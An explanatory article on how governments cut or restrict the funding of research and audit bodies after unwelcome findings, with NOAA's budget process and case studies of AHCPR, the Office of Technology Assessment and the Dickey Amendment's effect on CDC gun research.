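# Funding retaliation against government research and investigation bodies after unwelcome findings

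## How governments cut or restrict bodies that report to them

Governments fund many bodies to keep them informed. Statistical offices track jobs and prices, laboratories measure pollution, test ranges try out weapons, and auditors check how departments spend their money. The politicians who receive the results also decide these bodies' budgets. This usually causes little trouble, but occasionally a result embarrasses someone with power over the money, and the body that produced it loses funds, staff or its director.

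It is hard to tell whether the US Bureau of Agricultural Economics, which did research and forecasting for the Department of Agriculture, was abolished because of its work. *The Politics of Agency Termination* (Lewis, 2002) records that the bureau's cotton price predictions had angered some members of Congress, that a community survey in Mississippi had angered Southern conservatives over race, and that the conservative Farm Bureau Federation had consistently opposed it. After the Eisenhower administration took office in 1953, Agriculture Secretary Ezra Taft Benson abolished the bureau and gave its functions to two other services. Two of the three grievances concerned what the bureau had found or studied. But the Farm Bureau would presumably have wanted it abolished even without the forecasts and the survey, and new administrations often reorganize departments.

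Funding retaliation means cutting, restricting or threatening a public body's money, staff or leadership because of what it found or was about to examine. The cause is difficult to establish because it depends on what would have happened to the same body in the same year if its finding had been different. A cut that would have happened anyway is not retaliation, even if people resented the finding.

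Funding retaliation is easiest to distinguish from ordinary austerity, because austerity also cuts the budgets of neighboring bodies. It is harder to distinguish from a change of priorities. A government that campaigned on doing less climate research may close a laboratory whose results nobody in the cabinet has read. The two can overlap, since a government may stop funding a subject because it dislikes what the research will probably go on finding.

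Criticism of a body's work can also be honest. In 1950 and 1951 congressional investigators looked into the Reconstruction Finance Corporation, a federal lender, and both parties concluded that its lending policy had real problems. Democrats mainly wanted to put it under a single administrator, while Republicans wanted to abolish it. Lewis uses the episode to argue that judgments of an agency's failure depend on politics. So even when a body's work has a real fault, that fault may not be the reason for the punishment.

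### One office's money, from request to release

The Office of Oceanic and Atmospheric Research is the research arm of the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), the US weather and oceans agency. It runs ten laboratories and works with 16 university institutes. Its budget for fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026) goes through every stage at which a hostile official or legislator can intervene.

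The first opportunity to cut an office's budget comes inside the executive branch. According to the National Science Foundation's *Federal Budgeting and Appropriations Process*, the president's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) starts giving agencies guidance in July of the year before the request and makes the final decisions on their proposals. An office can lose a dispute over its funding at this stage without outsiders learning about it. The Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2026 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2025) describes a leaked internal OMB paper from April 2025 that would have ended or reduced some of the NOAA research office's grants and moved its remaining programs elsewhere in the agency.

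The president's budget request then sought no funding for the office. A request has no force until Congress passes an appropriation, a law letting an agency spend a stated sum. The administration said it wanted a leaner NOAA without activities that "do not warrant a federal role". Freedman (2026), in *Trump wants to slash funding for federal climate and weather research*, attributed the proposal to the office's climate change portfolio. Neither account links the proposal to a particular finding. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reported that the same request sought 57% less for the National Science Foundation and 24% less for NASA. A change of priorities explains the request at least as well as retaliation does.

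Congress then writes its own bills. Each chamber's appropriations committee works through 12 subcommittees, which hold hearings and then amend a draft that the subcommittee's chair usually supplies (Saturno and Lynch, 2023, *The Appropriations Process*). A hostile chair can therefore put a cut or a restriction into the text before anyone votes. Both chambers instead proposed funding for the research office. *Fiscal Year 2026 Appropriations Update* (bwebster, 2025), a post for the American Geophysical Union, lists $726.8 million in the House bill and $707.05 million in the Senate's.

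Congress missed the October deadline, passed a stopgap in November, and finished the full-year law in January 2026. President Trump signed it on January 23, keeping open laboratories in Oklahoma that his own budget request would have closed, according to KGOU's *Federal funding law includes money for Oklahoma weather, climate institutions* (2026). NOAA got $6.1 billion, $1.6 billion more than the request. Published figures for its research office differ. Freedman gave $634 million shortly before the final vote, while the House Science Committee's *A Review of the President's Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (2026) lists $649 million, down from $738 million in fiscal 2024. Part of the decrease occurred because Congress agreed to move some of the office's programs to the National Weather Service.

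After Congress enacts an agency's funding, OMB must apportion the money, releasing it for set periods or purposes, before the agency can spend it. The law allows 30 days for this. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *NIH funding in limbo as OMB misses 30-day deadline*, reported that the National Institutes of Health were still waiting on the thirtieth day and had made about 30% as many new and renewed competitive awards as was usual by that date. NOAA's funding was held up in April, three months after Congress had settled the amount. Newsmax's *Trump Admin Freezes NOAA Funding; Scientists Warn of Fallout* (2026) quotes Waleed Abdalati, who directs a NOAA partner institute at the University of Colorado, as saying that NOAA had paused all grant actions until officials approved a spending plan, and that his staff would go on furlough if no money came by May 15.

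Saturno and Lynch state that, except in limited circumstances, the executive may not refuse to spend money Congress has appropriated. The executive can partly get around this rule by delaying, because money that an agency has not committed by the legal deadline goes back to the Treasury. Using OMB's own data, the advocacy group Protect Democracy counted 164 late apportionments for fiscal 2026 and 167 that put money on lines from which agencies could not spend (*Apportionment Abuses Scorecard*, 2026). The group regards much of this as illegal, and courts are hearing some of the disputes.

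For fiscal 2027 the administration again requested zero funding. By late July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2027 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026), the House committee had instead proposed 2% less than the year before, with an instruction to keep the laboratories open. Although Congress largely protected NOAA's funding, the agency's workforce shrank by about a tenth, from the equivalent of over 12,200 full-time employees in fiscal 2024 to just over 11,000.

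### The levers, and who can pull them

| Lever | What it does | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for zero | Asks Congress to end the body's funding | The president alone |
| Enacted cut | Lowers the sum that the body may spend | Congress, normally with the president's signature |
| Rider | A clause in a spending law, usually beginning "none of the funds", that forbids or conditions a use of the money | Congress, normally with the president's signature |
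| Report language | Instructions in the committee document that accompanies a spending bill | The appropriations committees |
| Withheld funds | Delays or blocks money that Congress has enacted | The executive, within contested legal limits |
| Layoffs | Remove staff, often through a reduction in force, the formal federal procedure | The executive, unless a law protects staffing |
| Removal of the head | Ends one director's tenure and warns the next | The executive for most of its own bodies, unless a law protects the post |
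| Unfilled seats | Leave a board without the members that it needs to act | The president, by not nominating, or the Senate, by not confirming |
| Ban on publishing | Keeps finished work inside the government | The executive |

Cuts and restrictions that need Congress leave a text, and usually a vote, on the record. Those the executive can impose alone are faster and leave less of a record. They can also take effect before a legislature that supports the body can act. Freedman describes how the administration cancelled the New York lease of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, a climate modeling laboratory, and sent its staff to work remotely. By the time Congress told NASA to keep the institute and find it a new home, it had already lost the old one.

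Report language can protect a body as well as restrict it. Saturno and Lynch note that agencies tend to follow it, although it is not law unless the spending act incorporates it. According to bwebster's summary, the Senate committee wrote in its fiscal 2026 report that the contents should be treated as statute, not as suggestions. The senators probably would not have written this if they had expected agencies to follow the report as usual.

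The two branches can also act in sequence. When the executive pauses spending, the money stays uncommitted, and the legislature can then cancel it. In January 2025 an executive order paused spending under two earlier infrastructure and climate laws, and in July Congress cancelled the money NOAA had not yet committed from one of them. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated NOAA's share at $384 million, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) FY2026 Budget Request and Appropriations* (2026).

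### Five tests of motive

Since the people who cut a budget seldom announce that they are punishing anyone, the motive has to come from circumstances. Five questions cover most of what an outsider can check:

1. Was there a specific finding?
2. Did the action follow it closely?
3. Did the body lose more than comparable bodies?
4. What did the decision-makers say?
5. Does another explanation fit as well?

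A hypothetical Bridge Testing Office has a budget of $50 million a year within a transport department that has $20 billion. In March the office publishes measurements showing that one in five bridges from a flagship program fails its load test. In June a House subcommittee proposes cutting the office's budget by 40%, to $30 million, and the department's by 5%, to $19 billion. Congress enacts both cuts.

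The finding is specific, and three months is close. The date of the report is not enough, though. Had the president's request in February already proposed $30 million, the report could not have caused the cut unless officials had seen a draft. Suppose that the request was for $49 million, so that the change came after publication. (Timing proves little for a body that publishes every month, since any cut will come soon after some finding.)

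If the office had been cut by 5%, like the department as a whole, it would have lost $2.5 million. It lost $20 million, or 40% of its budget, which is $17.5 million more. But a small office's budget varies more from year to year than a whole department's, so the department's five other testing and statistics offices are a better comparison. They lost between 2% and 9%. At the drafting session, the subcommittee chair complained that the office had become an advocate. The complaint suggests retaliation, but it is also consistent with an honest belief that the measurements were bad.

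The answer to the last question changes the picture most. The office had just finished a one-off national survey that cost $12 million a year, so its continuing work cost $38 million. The fall from $38 million to $30 million is 21%. The comparison is now between 21% for the office and 9% for its worst-hit neighbor, rather than between 40% and 5%. Retaliation is still a plausible explanation for the difference, but the case for it is moderate, where it first looked overwhelming. An admission from the chair would make the case strong, but the lack of one would weaken it only a little, since anyone who retaliates has good reason to give a different account.

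### How often agencies end anyway

A closure is weaker evidence of retaliation if agencies often close for other reasons. Lewis found that 251 of the 426 US administrative agencies created between 1946 and 1997 no longer existed by the end of that period. He prints this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%, the figure in The Wilson Quarterly's *Bureaucratic Deaths*. The 251 terminations amount to a little under 4% a year over the roughly 6,500 agency-years in his data. The traditional belief was that agencies hardly ever close, and in 1976 the political scientist Herbert Kaufman found only 27 terminations in a sample of 421.

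Lewis then estimated what affects the hazard rate, roughly the chance that an agency ends in a given year if it has lasted until then. The rate was about 67% higher when the president was from a different party than the president in office when the agency was created. It was about twice as high when one party held both Congress and the White House. A complete swing from one party's unified control to the other's raised it by 236%. Agencies created by statute were about half as likely to end as those created by executive action. A change of power gives an opportunity both to people who resent a finding and to people who never wanted the agency, so the timing of a closure soon after an election does not show which motive was behind it.

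Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, asked at what age an agency is most at risk of being closed. In their model, a politician cannot see directly whether an agency is faithful and competent, and learns from rare bad events such as scandals or visible failures. Closing an agency is costly and practically irreversible, so the politician acts only when the evidence outweighs both the cost and the value of waiting for more information. The risk should start near zero, because a new agency has had no time to fail, then rise to a single peak and decline, because older agencies have usually proved themselves. In a trimmed version of the same data, with 227 terminations among 398 agencies, the raw risk of closure peaked at about five years. Their fitted curves put the peak between five and 12 years, and they settle on 12 in their conclusion.

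They also found fewer terminations when the federal deficit was high, the opposite of what cost-cutting would predict. The effect shrank when they controlled for the number of new agencies, and it lost statistical significance in one of three models. Even so, budget pressure is a weaker default explanation for abolishing an agency than it sounds.

These rates apply only loosely to research and testing bodies. Both studies leave out research institutions and advisory bodies. Both count an agency as terminated if it lost its name, place and original functions, even if its staff and some of its work continued elsewhere. Carpenter and Lewis also chose not to count agencies that budget cuts had ended in all but name, reasoning that such cases are rare. Most of the levers in the table stop short of abolition, and neither study gives a base rate for something like a 40% cut to a body that continues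 to exist.

### Why the known cases are a biased sample

Lewis objected that Kaufman's sample left out agencies that were both created and abolished between 1923 and 1973, and so overstated how durable agencies are. Collections of retaliation cases have a similar fault. A case enters the record only if the body published its finding, officials took visible action, and a journalist, legislator or employee connected the two. If a director shelves a study after a phone call from the budget office, the case goes unrecorded. When people avoid, soften or withhold lawful work for fear of punishment, it is usually called a chilling effect. Where this effect is strong, officials don't need to make cuts.

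Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that government bodies reach 100 unwelcome findings in a decade. Staff soften or bury 30 of them and publish the other 70. Of those 70, 60 draw nothing worse than complaints and ten lead to a cut or a dismissal, six of which the press reports. Someone who collects cases from the press will find only those six, and can't work out from them how many published findings were punished or how many findings were softened or buried. They might conclude that unwelcome findings usually bring punishment, although six in seven of the published ones did not, or they might see so few cases that they think the danger is small, and overlook the 30 that staff softened or buried. Those 30 are probably not a random sample, since people have most reason to drop the findings they expect to harm them most.

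## 1995: Congress closes its technology office and cuts the health research agency

Republicans took control of both chambers of Congress in January 1995 and began cutting spending. By the end of September they had closed the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on science, and the House had tried to end funding for the Agency for Health Care Policy and Research (AHCPR), a research body in the executive branch. The same Congress also targeted the injury center at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. OTA and AHCPR had both made enemies by publishing unwelcome findings. Those findings were a large part of why AHCPR came under attack, but probably only a small part of why OTA was closed.

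### Back surgeons against a guideline

Congress created AHCPR in 1989 to find out which medical treatments work. The agency funded research on how patients fared and sponsored guidelines for doctors, but it could not regulate medicine or decide what insurers paid for. *Practice Guidelines* (Jaggar 1995), testimony for the General Accounting Office, Congress's auditor, put the agency's fiscal 1995 budget at $163 million and its staff at 271. About $6 million of the budget went to guidelines.

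One of the agency's research teams reviewed the published studies of surgery for low back pain. *AHCPR and the changing politics of health services research* (Gray, Gusmano and Collins, 2003), whose account is reprinted in The New Republic's *The North American Spine Society Has A Track Record*, reports that the team found no evidence to support spinal fusion, an operation that joins vertebrae, and found that complications were common. The physician Richard Deyo is a little more cautious in *Hope or Hype*, a set of lecture slides, writing that fusion had few validated uses and that the researchers recommended randomized trials. Fusion was the fastest-growing back operation, and the screws used in it could add $13,000 to the bill, so the lack of evidence was awkward for the surgeons, even though it did not establish that fusion fails.

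The guideline, dated December 1994, covered acute low back pain. A panel of 23 people, four of them surgeons, recommended treatment without surgery for most acute problems. Doctors were free to ignore the guideline, but surgeons worried that insurers might follow it, according to the journalist Shannon Brownlee, quoted in The American Prospect. Medicare, the federal insurance program for older people, might start paying for some back operations only if the patient joined a clinical trial, and might stop paying altogether if the trial went badly. Private insurers were likely to do the same.

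The North American Spine Society, a professional body for back surgeons, had begun its attack before the guideline came out. In a 1994 letter to the journal *Spine*, a committee of the society criticized the methods of the literature review and accused the agency of wasting taxpayers' money. It also said it feared that payers or regulators would use the conclusions to limit fusion operations. Neil Kahanovitz, a surgeon on the society's board, then founded a lobby group, the Center for Patient Advocacy, which organized letters to Congress. He also used personal contacts, including a patient who worked for Representative Henry Bonilla. Bonilla became one of three House members leading the effort to end the agency's funding. According to The New Republic, all three energetically promoted the surgeons' argument that the agency was paying for unsound research. Meanwhile, Sofamor Danek, a device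 company, sought a court injunction to block the guideline.

*The messenger under attack* (Deyo, Psaty and colleagues, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 1997) treated such campaigns as intimidation of researchers by special-interest groups. Deyo had sat on the guideline panel, so he is not a neutral source. His slides also describe what happened to two of his co-authors. After Bruce Psaty linked some blood pressure drugs to heart attacks, Pfizer demanded all his records on the subject. Greg Simon's work on chemical sensitivity led to five inquiries over 13 months, none of which found grounds for an investigation. Unlike those campaigns against individual researchers, the spine surgeons' campaign targeted the agency that funded the research, so it also put at risk unrelated studies of heart disease, prostate surgery and pressure ulcers.

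AHCPR had angered surgeons before without endangering its budget. In 1993 three groups of eye specialists attacked its study of cataract surgery. They did not attack the agency itself, and they dropped their criticism when the study's data helped them discredit a government report alleging widespread unnecessary operations. The spine surgeons never found a use for the findings they disliked, and by 1995 they were dealing with a House majority that, in words The New Republic reprints, was "prepared to believe the worst about the agency".

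### From zero to $125 million

By late June 1995, Congress's budget resolution, which sets overall spending totals, assumed the agency would close, according to a headline in the Pink Sheet's *FDA's FY 1996 spending bill passes unamended by House panel*. Deyo reports that the House spending bill for fiscal 1996 then gave it no money.

The agency also had supporters outside government. In *The Future for The Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality*, Frist recalls that the Princeton economist Uwe Reinhardt came to him with an urgent request about the agency when he was a new senator. The Congressional Record (1995) for September 5 includes an article defending the agency by three former members of Congress, drawn from both parties. One of them, Willis Gradison, by then ran the Health Insurance Association of America. Insurers had good reason to want an agency that identified wasteful treatment.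 Deyo credits intense lobbying by professional societies for the Senate's decision to restore the money.

According to AHCPR's newsletter, Congress finally gave the agency $125.3 million for fiscal 1996. That was 23% less than the previous year's $163 million, close to the 25% cut that Deyo gives. An agency spokeswoman later told Managed Care (1999) that "we were cut in half", which these figures do not support. The agency had reduced its payments to researchers while the outcome was in doubt, and it now restored nearly half of that money. Deyo writes that the agency started no new projects for years, but in its newsletter the agency promised some new awards in 1996.

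The agency also stopped writing guidelines. In April 1996 its administrator, Clifton Gaus, told House appropriators that it would supply evidence reviews to medical societies and health plans, which could write their own guidelines. Gaus (1997), in *Testimony on the President's FY 1988 Budget Request for the AHCPR* (1988 is a misprint for 1998), presented the change as a partnership with the private sector, while Deyo attributes it to intimidation.

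The case for changing the program was respectable. Jaggar had found that family doctors made little use of the earliest guidelines, and one physician said that the long version of a guideline took about five hours to read. The guideline on depression ran to 327 pages, against 44 for one that a large health plan had produced. In July 1995 the agency's answer to these criticisms was to write shorter guidelines on narrower topics, with standing panels of experts. Nine months later, after the attempt to abolish it, the agency was giving up the work entirely. Deyo's explanation fits that sequence better than Gaus's. It also means that Congress did not have to forbid the guidelines, because the agency gave up the work, which took under 4% of its budget, presumably to protect the rest. The back-pain guideline was obsolete within 18 months, Deyo said in Dynamic Chiropractic's *AHCPR Low Back Guideline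 Is Obsolete, Says Richard Deyo, MD*, and the agency no longer had a program for writing a replacement.

The evidence of motive is strongest on two tests, the finding and the decision-makers' statements. Opponents named the research they objected to, and the House members who led the attack on the agency repeated their complaint. The timing is close but hard to interpret, because the guideline appeared only weeks before the new majority took office. The House bill that funded health programs also cut the departments it covered by about 14% overall and ended some 170 programs, so the agency was not alone in facing closure.

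Gaus's earlier work is another possible explanation. The Gray Sheet's *AHCPR's New Administrator Is HHS Health Reform Advisor Gaus* reported that he had spent the year before his nomination working with the White House on President Clinton's health plan. Republicans who had fought that plan had reason to distrust his agency whatever it concluded about backs. The new majority would therefore probably have cut the agency somewhat in any case, and the surgeons provided a specific accusation and members willing to press it. The evidence that the back research caused the attempt to abolish the agency is fairly strong, but it is weaker for the final 23% cut, some of which might have happened anyway.

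### The technology office

Congress set up the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to get technical advice without relying on the executive branch. Six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties, governed it. The Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment* (2020) counts about 750 assessments, papers and other publications over the office's lifetime. In 1995 the office had a budget of about $22 million and some 200 people, including contractors.

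The office's best-known quarrel was over missile defense. In 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned shield against ballistic missiles, and the office published critical studies of it. Rush Holt, a physicist who served in the House, later said the office's view was that the technology "wouldn't work as claimed". In 1984 the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused some of the office's staff of putting the political goal of discrediting the plan ahead of balanced analysis, and of disclosing sensitive information. Experts from the missile defense program and Los Alamos National Laboratory questioned the accuracy of one study. Three outside analysts chosen by the office's director commended it and advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage called the analysts unsympathetic to strategic defense, though the same paper praised the office's quality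 controls in general. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms said the office had been "obsessed" with proving Reagan wrong and that its work on the subject was "pernicious and distorted".

In June 1995, seven years after Helms's speech, a House subcommittee under Ron Packard, a California Republican, tried to close the office by leaving it out of the spending bill for Congress's own operations. The American Institute of Physics bulletin *Office of Technology Assessment Survives First Vote* (1995) describes the House votes that followed. Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, proposed moving the office into the Congressional Research Service with $15 million. The House approved his wording by 228 to 201 but then rejected the money by 214 to 213. Democrats charged that the Republican leadership had ignored two of their members who were trying to vote. After an uproar, the leaders set the result aside, and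 the House approved the money by 220 to 204. The Congressional Research Service's history states that Houghton's amendment did not pass, but it also quotes a Senate committee report that says the House adopted it.

In July the Senate voted 54 to 45 against a similar attempt to save the office, AIP's *Senate Votes to Terminate OTA; Action Shifts to Conference Committee* (1995) reported. Negotiators from the two chambers agreed on July 27 to eliminate it. The office closed on September 29, according to AcademyHealth, an organization for health services researchers, and Congress provided $3.6 million for the shutdown.

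The dispute over missile defense is a poor explanation for the office's closure. If that grievance had been decisive, the budget might have been expected to suffer earlier, but the office's appropriation kept growing after the dispute. It peaked in fiscal 1992 when adjusted for inflation and in fiscal 1995 in cash terms. The delay does not rule the grievance out, because resentful members may have lacked the votes until 1995. The grievance may also have survived as a general belief that the office leaned left. But Packard, who wrote the cut, did not complain about missile defense or bias in the floor speeches that the Congressional Research Service quotes. He said, "I admit OTA has done a good job," and argued that other agencies could do the same work. Someone with a grudge might have made the same argument, but would hardly have needed to praise the office.

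The technology office also drew ordinary complaints, some of them fair. Its reports could take 18 months or more, and Robert Walker, a former chairman of the House science committee, wrote in 2001 that too many came well after Congress had decided. Senators had been asking about duplication since 1979. The new majority had also promised to cut Congress's staff, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *Fact Sheet Office of Technology Assessment* attributes the closure to that pledge.

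The pledge explains the timing better than the old complaints do. A shortage of money explains little, because the House bill was already $26 million under its spending limit, by the count of its senior Democrat, Vic Fazio, which left enough room for the office's $22 million. The Senate committee's version of the bill was about 8% smaller than the year before, while the office lost all its funding. That disproportionate loss looks suspicious on the comparison test. However, a leadership that wanted to close something visible had few easier choices than a small agency whose work, it could argue, larger ones already covered. Overall, the evidence for retaliation is weak. The grievance over missile defense may have lost the office a few supporters, which mattered in a 54 to 45 vote, but the closure can be explained without it.

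The office had defenders in both parties. Orrin Hatch and Ted Stevens, both Republicans, co-sponsored the Senate rescue, and Henry Hyde spoke for Houghton's plan in the House. But the office had much less support outside Congress than the health agency did. Hospitals, insurers and medical societies used AHCPR's research and could press senators to save it, whereas the technology office worked for the legislators who were voting on it. Its governing board was also incomplete, because the House had not formally appointed its members that session. A presidential veto was unlikely too. Before the final negotiations, AIP predicted that Clinton would probably not confront Congress over how it ran its own business, and warned that without significant public support the office's money "could fall by the wayside".

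## 1993 to 2014: The Dickey Amendment and other spending clauses that restrict research

The campaign against the injury center at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) grew out of one original study, about guns kept at home, unlike the surgeons' attack on AHCPR, which was over a review of other people's studies. In 1996 Congress responded by adding a one-sentence clause, usually known as the Dickey Amendment, to a spending law. The clause forbade the center to promote gun control. It did not mention research, but the center gave up nearly all its research on guns.

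### Guns in the home

Many Americans keep a gun for protection. *Gun Ownership as a Risk Factor for Homicide in the Home* (Kellermann, Rivara and colleagues, 1993) examined whether it protects them. The CDC-funded study compared homes where a homicide had occurred with similar homes where none had. This case-control design suits rare events, because following ordinary households until enough homicides occurred would take decades.

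The researchers started with 1,860 homicides in the counties around Seattle, Memphis and Cleveland between 1987 and 1992. Of these, 444 happened in the victim's home. They set aside 24 cases, and for 93% of the rest they interviewed someone who could answer for the victim. They then matched nearly every victim with a control, a person from the same neighborhood of the same sex, race and age range, which left 388 matched pairs.

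Such a study produces an odds ratio. It is calculated only from pairs in which one household had a gun and the other did not, because the other pairs give no information about the effect of guns. If, hypothetically, only the victim's household had a gun in 35 of 100 pairs, and only the control's household had one in 20, the odds ratio would be 35 divided by 20, or 1.75. Because homicide is rare, the odds ratio is close to the risk of homicide in a household with a gun divided by the risk in one without. After adjusting for drug use, arrests, fights in the home and other differences, Kellermann and colleagues got an odds ratio of 2.7, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 4.4. Virtually all of the extra risk was of homicide by a relative or intimate acquaintance.

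The obvious objection is that danger may lead people to buy guns. *The Myth of the lack of Public Health Research on Firearms* (Lott 2019), testimony by an economist who opposes gun control, compares the design to a study of hospitals. People who died during a given year are more likely than their neighbors to have been in a hospital that year, but mostly because they were already ill. The researchers adjusted for drugs, arrests and fights, but they could not adjust for dangers they did not measure. The identity of the killers slightly supports the researchers' conclusion. If people had bought guns mainly for protection from outsiders, the homes with guns should have had more killings by outsiders, and there was little sign of that. But the same pattern would appear if people had bought guns because they lived with someone violent.

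Lott also asserts that the gun kept in the home was the murder weapon in only eight of the 444 cases. If he is right, the gun was more often a sign of a dangerous household than the means of killing. The interviews were also a weakness, because someone else always answered for the victim while most controls answered for themselves, and the two groups of respondents may not have been equally willing to admit to gun ownership. In a later reply to critics, Kellermann cited a 1997 study that linked legal handgun purchases to a lasting rise in the risk of violent death. That supports the association, although people who buy handguns may already face more danger than people who don't. The 1993 finding was respectable but left open the question of cause, which usually takes more research to settle.

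The study became a political issue the day it appeared. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Homes With Guns Have Bigger Risk of Homicide, Study Finds* (1993), gun-control groups used it to argue for the Brady bill, which proposed background checks on handgun buyers. The National Rifle Association (NRA), the main lobby for gun owners, questioned the methods.

### From abolition to a clause

The CDC's National Center for Injury Prevention and Control had existed only since June 1992. The NRA began campaigning against it soon after the article appeared, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How the NRA Suppressed Gun Violence Research*. The Consortium of Social Science Associations reported in its newsletter, *Volume 15 Issue 8* (1996), that by 1996 the NRA was lobbying Congress to abolish the whole center, including its work on car crashes, falls, fires and drownings. Frederick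 Rivara, one of the article's authors, told The World (2015) that the CDC "had funded it and they stood by it".

In the spring of 1996 the CDC's director, David Satcher, and the injury center's director, Mark Rosenberg, appeared before the House subcommittee that handled health spending. Several Republican members told them that the gun research seemed to serve political goals. Rosenberg replied that violence was the second leading cause of death among people aged 15 to 24, and that gun research received less than 5% of the center's funding. The subcommittee's chairman, John Porter of Illinois, asked whether the center would release Arthur Kellermann's data. Rosenberg said Kellermann had agreed to release it once he finished his study. Porter's question was fair and not hostile, since he defended the center on the House floor two months later.

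The name "Dickey Amendment" is misleading. According to the Congressional Record for July 11, 1996, David Obey, a Wisconsin Democrat, told the House that Jay Dickey, an Arkansas Republican, had first proposed a different amendment in subcommittee. As Obey understood it, that amendment would have ended the CDC's ability to do research on gun control. Obey said he voted against it because he thought that scientists, not politicians, should choose research topics. He and Bob Livingston, a Louisiana Republican, then sponsored a narrower text, which provided that "none of the funds made available for injury prevention and control" at the CDC "may be used to advocate or promote gun control". Lockwood (2018), in *Arkansan ushered in guns-research curbs, came to regret 1990s push*, names Dickey as the drafter, but Obey was describing his own clause while the bill was still before the House.

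Obey and Livingston also added a paragraph of report language. In it, they acknowledged that the CDC might need to collect data on gun violence and asked for objective research and impartial peer review. They also stated that the CDC had no business trying "to discourage responsible private gun ownership".

In the full committee, Dickey then moved $2.6 million from the injury center to a program that trains health workers for underserved areas. The center had spent the same amount on gun research the year before. Nita Lowey, a New York Democrat, and Michael Castle, a Delaware Republican, tried to reverse the transfer on the House floor. The House allowed 40 minutes of debate on their amendment, which left the ban on advocacy in place.

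Some members opposed Lowey's amendment for reasons unconnected with guns. Charles Stenholm, a Texas Democrat, said his rural district needed doctors. But by Castle's figures, the training program was already due to grow by 12.8% without Dickey's $2.6 million, and by 23% with it. Obey opposed the amendment because he thought gun research had become so controversial at the CDC that the money would do more good elsewhere. By that reasoning, a lobby can get a program cut by attacking it for long enough.

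Other members objected to the research itself. Henry Bonilla, who had helped lead the attack on AHCPR the year before, called it a "politically correct study". John Hostettler, an Indiana Republican, said he could save taxpayers the $2.6 million by telling them for free that guns can be dangerous. Bob Barr, a Georgia Republican, argued that injuries are not diseases and so were outside the CDC's remit, but he did not propose ending its work on car crashes.

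Congress eventually restored the $2.6 million, but it earmarked the money for research on traumatic brain injury.

### Why a ban on advocacy stopped research

Members on both sides of the July debate expected gun research to survive. Obey said that Dickey's transfer did not limit it and that only the clause directly affected the CDC's work. Constance Morella, a Maryland Republican who supported Lowey, predicted that the center would continue the research and take the money from other violence programs, such as those protecting women. Instead, the center cut gun research, and Rosenberg later told MPR News (*How the NRA worked to stifle gun violence research*, 2018) that the cuts had reduced it by 90%.

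One reason was that Congress did not define "promote", and a result can promote a policy without its author recommending anything. Kellermann and colleagues had concluded that guns kept at home raise the risk of homicide "rather than confer protection". Anyone who believed this might decide not to own a gun, which is close to what the report language told the CDC not to encourage. A cautious official could not be sure that a repeat of the 1993 study would be lawful if it reached the same result. *"Gun Violence" Research*, published by the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, has since described the clause as a ban on paying for "research advocating gun control", which implies that a study itself can be advocacy.

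Officials also had personal reasons for caution. Spending money in a way Congress has prohibited can violate the Antideficiency Act, the main law against unauthorized federal spending. An employee who violates the Act may be suspended or dismissed, and a knowing and willful violation is a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. Almost no one has been prosecuted, but few officials would want to take that risk for a grant their agency could do without.

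Barr had already written to Satcher to complain about a newsletter that the CDC helped fund. After 1996, anyone who disliked a gun study could accuse the CDC of breaking the law, not merely of bias. Even an unfounded accusation takes time to answer. The inquiries into Greg Simon's research on chemical sensitivity came to nothing, but he still had to go through them.

Fear for the rest of the budget was probably the strongest reason. Rosenberg told Lockwood that CDC officials were afraid Congress would cut "other things that they desperately need". A rough calculation shows why they might have given way. Lowey put the injury center's budget at $43 million, so the $2.6 million for gun research was about 6% of it. If every dollar of injury research is equally valuable, dropping the gun research was the better choice if keeping it raised the chance of the center's abolition by more than six percentage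 points. The NRA was already lobbying for abolition, so a director could easily have believed that it did. After the earmark for brain injury, restarting gun research also meant taking money from something else. AHCPR had made much the same choice that spring, when it gave up its guidelines to protect the rest of its work.

The share of the budget greatly understates what the CDC gave up. The agency kept counting gun deaths but largely stopped studying what might prevent them. Members told the House that guns caused about 37,900 of the roughly 145,000 injury deaths among Americans each year, about a quarter. Some of the abandoned projects dealt with questions other than whether to own a gun. According to Lowey, CDC researchers had been studying why some young people in inner cities used guns and others in the same places did not, and how trauma surgeons could keep wounded teenagers from being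 shot again.

Rosenberg lost his job in 1999 and has said that the CDC fired him. NRA-ILA's *Taxpayer-Funded Advocacy* (2021) attributes his "involuntary exit" to his public comments and to CDC-funded research. Rosenberg and his opponents largely agree about the cause, although the NRA did not make the decision and might exaggerate its own influence. The dismissal came three years after the clause, so it cannot explain why the center began to withdraw from the subject, but it did give his successors a good reason not to return to it.

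In January 2013, after the school shooting in Newtown, Connecticut, the previous month, President Obama directed federal health agencies to sponsor gun research and to take the clause literally, as a limit on advocacy. The CDC still did little. The Congressional Digest mentions both a shortage of money, since Congress refused Obama's request for $10 million, and what some believed was fear of a political backlash. The CDC's limited response suggests that misreading the clause was not the only obstacle to research.

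### The case for the clause

The text of the clause did not ban gun research, as its defenders point out. Dickey told NPR in 2015 that it forbade only collecting data in order to advocate gun control. Alex Azar, the health secretary under President Trump, said in 2018 that the clause did not stop the CDC from doing research. Lott notes that a CDC-funded study of gun crime in Wilmington, Delaware, came out in 2015, while the clause was still in force.

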